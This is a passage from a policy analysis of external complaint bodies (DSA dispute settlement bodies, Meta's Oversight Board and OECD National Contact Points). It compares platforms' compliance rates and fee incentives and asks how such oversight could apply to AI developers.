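Most dispute bodies do not know whether platforms carry out their decisions. Appeals Centre Europe does not receive consistent information on this, and it knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms carried out its decisions on disputes brought by three civil society groups. In the others, the platforms rejected the decision or did not respond. One dispute concerned a TikTok video that used AI to show a newsreader making false statements about the war in Ukraine. In March 2026 or soon after, the centre decided that the video broke TikTok's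 rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

User Rights publishes the best figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports two measures from User Rights' 2025 data. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful, though the Meta figures are hardly favorable to it.

| Platform | Content handled in line with User Rights' finding | Complainants who got what they wanted |
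|---|---|---|
| TikTok | nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | not given | 53% |
| Meta | about 13% | under 7% |

Neither column is strictly an implementation rate. The first also counts cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to implement. The second includes people whose complaints deserved to fail. Both also count corrections that platforms made as soon as they heard of a dispute. These early corrections settled 35.8% of completed cases overall, but more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

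TikTok appears less cooperative with another body, Appeals Centre Europe. By the end of August 2025, it had told the centre how it would respond to 20 rulings overturning its decisions and had carried out half of those rulings, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The sample is tiny, but a platform can evidently follow one reviewer's findings more readily than another's.

A platform can refuse a decision without breaching the act. Regulators can fine platforms for failing to engage in good faith, but a polite refusal may well count as good faith. The act lists carrying out these decisions as one way very large platforms can reduce the risks they create, and it requires platforms to publish the share they implement. Requiring a reason for each refusal would add little work. The European Commission has published a study of possible improvements (*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement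 under Article 21 of the DSA*), and on 4 December 2026 it invited public comments for an evaluation of the whole act, including this part (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)).

### What the fees encourage

Users pay nothing or a nominal sum, and the platforms pay the bodies for handling cases. Sullivan, who leads an industry association for online safety, and his co-authors object that platforms currently pay whether they win or lose. They argue that the fees were supposed to reward quality but now reward quantity, and they want the effects studied soon.

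Impress Dispute Resolutions, which opened in September 2026 and handles illegal content, including deepfakes, announced that platforms will pay the costs when it decides against them (Impress Dispute Resolutions, 2026). A body that earned money only from decisions against platforms would have a financial reason to find against them every time.

Users also choose which body to approach, and a body known for siding with users will attract more of them. This tempts bodies to favor users, the opposite of the temptation in competing industry schemes. Platforms have an interest in exaggerating this risk, and no published figures show that it has distorted decisions. A regulator could check by having several bodies independently decide the same sample of old cases.

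### National Contact Points

The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies are recommendations that just over 50 governments have agreed to promote. Each government must run a National Contact Point, usually a small office in a ministry, where anyone with a legitimate interest can complain that a company has ignored the guidelines. Unions and campaign groups bring many of the cases. The office first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If so, the office offers mediation, which the company may decline, and then publishes a statement. Some offices, though not the American one, also say whether the company broke the guidelines.

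Contact points have received more than 600 complaints since 2000. In the 2010s they rejected roughly a third at the first stage, and by the OECD's count a little over a third of those they accepted ended in an agreement. Overall, perhaps one complaint in four reached one. OECD Watch, a network of organisations that help complainants, applied a stricter test. It judged that 14% of 250 complaints that communities and campaigners had filed by 2015 had produced some benefit, and that 1% had directly improved the victims' conditions. Both counts could be correct, because an agreement may promise only a new company policy.

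Few complaints concern technology. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, whose surveillance software they believed Bahrain had used against activists. The office could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it found that the company had neither a human rights policy nor adequate checks on its customers. In 2021 Rohingya refugee groups complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread hatred against them in Myanmar, and asked the company to pay for education in their camps. Neither case concerned generative AI or the workers who label training data, but the guidelines have explicitly covered the development and use of technology since 2023, and data workers could use their chapter on employment.

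A company that refuses to take part normally risks only an unfavourable statement. In 2015 Canada went further and withdrew its trade support abroad from China Gold International Resources, a mining company that had not engaged with the Canadian office. A similar penalty would matter to an AI developer that depends on government contracts or export promotion.

### AI developers and international AI bodies

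No AI developer is publicly known to let people harmed by its models complain to an outside reviewer whose findings it has promised to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal account closures to the company itself. Anthropic's outside trust helps choose its directors but does not hear complaints. Meta comes closest with its Oversight Board, but the board reviews posts and accounts, not chatbot answers.

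In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce the risks the service creates. But the designation gives ChatGPT's users no right to an outside review, because Articles 20 and 21 of the Act apply to online platforms, not search engines.

The Oversight Board would like to work with AI companies. In July 2026 it published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, an evaluation of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its researchers asked the models for material criticising governments, such as flyers and poems, and found some of them significantly less likely to criticise restrictive regimes. The research is useful, but it was not a response to a complaint, and only Meta has ever committed to responding to the Board. According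 to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, no other company has publicly shown interest in working with it.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, published by Tech Policy Press, the Board also sets out what an independent body at a frontier AI company would need. The minimum includes funding the company cannot revoke, members it cannot dismiss without cause, published reasons, and a public response to every decision and recommendation. These are sound conditions for independence, but they do not include a right for harmed people to bring a case, or any remedy for them. A company could meet every condition with a body that only comments on its policies.

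The new international AI bodies do not take complaints either. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The OECD collects reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news, but recording an incident does not oblige anyone to repair the harm. A person defamed by a chatbot can sue, complain to a data protection authority, or report the company to an AI Act authority, which need not reply. Internationally, a National Contact Point is probably the best option, provided the company agrees to talk.

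### Whether lessons about states apply to companies

Much of the evidence on advisory findings comes from the UN treaty bodies, which deal with governments. Companies should in theory be easier to persuade, because a government controls its own police and can change its own laws, while a company has to obey the courts, regulators can fine it and its customers can leave. TikTok's record with User Rights fits this view, as does YouTube's decision to start sharing content after the criticism of October 2025.

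Meta's record shows that fear of regulators and customers is not enough to ensure compliance, though it may be necessary. Meta faces the same law and regulators as TikTok and sells to many of the same advertisers, and the remedy is usually just to restore or remove a post. Yet Meta handled about 13% of cases in line with User Rights' findings, compared with nearly 90% at TikTok.

Meta also treats different reviewers differently. By the Board's account, Meta has kept its promise to carry out the Board's orders on individual posts. But it left several racist posts about footballers on Instagram after Appeals Centre Europe found that they broke its rules. Removing a post takes the same effort in both cases, but Meta founded the Board and publicly promised to obey it. The Board also issues only a few dozen decisions a year, which journalists read, while the dispute bodies issue thousands that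 almost nobody sees. This resembles the finding about states, whose compliance seems to depend on publicity and on who supervises them. The comparison does not show which factor matters most, since the promise, the press coverage and the small number of cases all apply to the Board.

Companies, like states, seem more willing to carry out remedies that demand less of them. Meta carries out the Board's orders on single posts but has demonstrably completed only 19% of the Board's recommendations, which can require new software, more staff or a change of policy. European governments likewise cancelled deportations more readily than they investigated their police. The Meta comparison has the same weakness as the European one. The orders on posts are binding as well as easier to carry out, so effort alone may not explain the difference.

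Meta's refusals under Article 21 are probably due to the combined cost of the cases, which are cheap individually. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70% of the disputes it reviewed over their decisions to leave up reported hate speech. A platform that accepted those findings would have to change how it moderates posts in Slovak and Polish, which would cost more than deleting a few hundred posts.

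Pi and colleagues found similar influences across 43 disputes about AI, which involved both companies and public bodies. Outcomes depended on visibility and coalitions, on how much the institution stood to lose by changing, and on whether anyone could enforce a decision in its jurisdiction. Student protests made the British government withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. Employee protests ended Google's work on Project Maven, a US military AI contract. Publicity probably achieves less in ordinary cases than in high-profile disputes like these. Hundreds of thousands of people make appeals that the Oversight Board never hears, and their cases get no publicity.

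Companies can also try to avoid oversight by leaving a voluntary scheme, as Ryanair did, or by disputing a foreign authority's jurisdiction, as Clearview AI does. States can withdraw from UN complaint procedures, but few have.

A designer can therefore expect companies, like states, to resist expensive and systemic remedies, especially when nobody monitors them. But averages from Geneva or Strasbourg will not predict what a particular company does, because two platforms in the same scheme differ by a factor of seven. A new AI reviewer should publish results for each company from its first year. The law could let it issue binding rulings against companies whose record stays poor and give only advice to cooperative ones.

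The table applies the seven questions to the three kinds of body as they stand in December 2026.

| Question | Oversight Board | Digital Services Act dispute bodies | National Contact Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, after Meta's final decision; the Board hears very few | Platform users in the EU and people who reported content | Anyone with a legitimate interest, including unions and campaign groups |
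| Who pays? | Meta, through a trust funded through 2028 | Platforms, mostly through case fees | Governments |
| What can the body see? | What Meta supplies | What the platform supplies; often nothing, which leads to a default decision | What the two sides supply |
| Do findings bind? | On individual posts, under Meta's charter promise; recommendations do not | No | No, and the company may refuse to take part |
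| Are remedies specific? | Yes for posts; recommendations vary | Yes: restore or remove a post or an account | Only if the two sides agree on details |
| Does anyone publish follow-up? | Yes, for recommendations, though the headline figure flatters Meta | Patchy; User Rights gives rates for each platform | Varies by country |
| What happens on refusal? | Meta must explain itself within 60 days | Usually nothing; a regulator can act if the platform has not engaged in good faith | A public statement; in Canada, possible loss of trade support |
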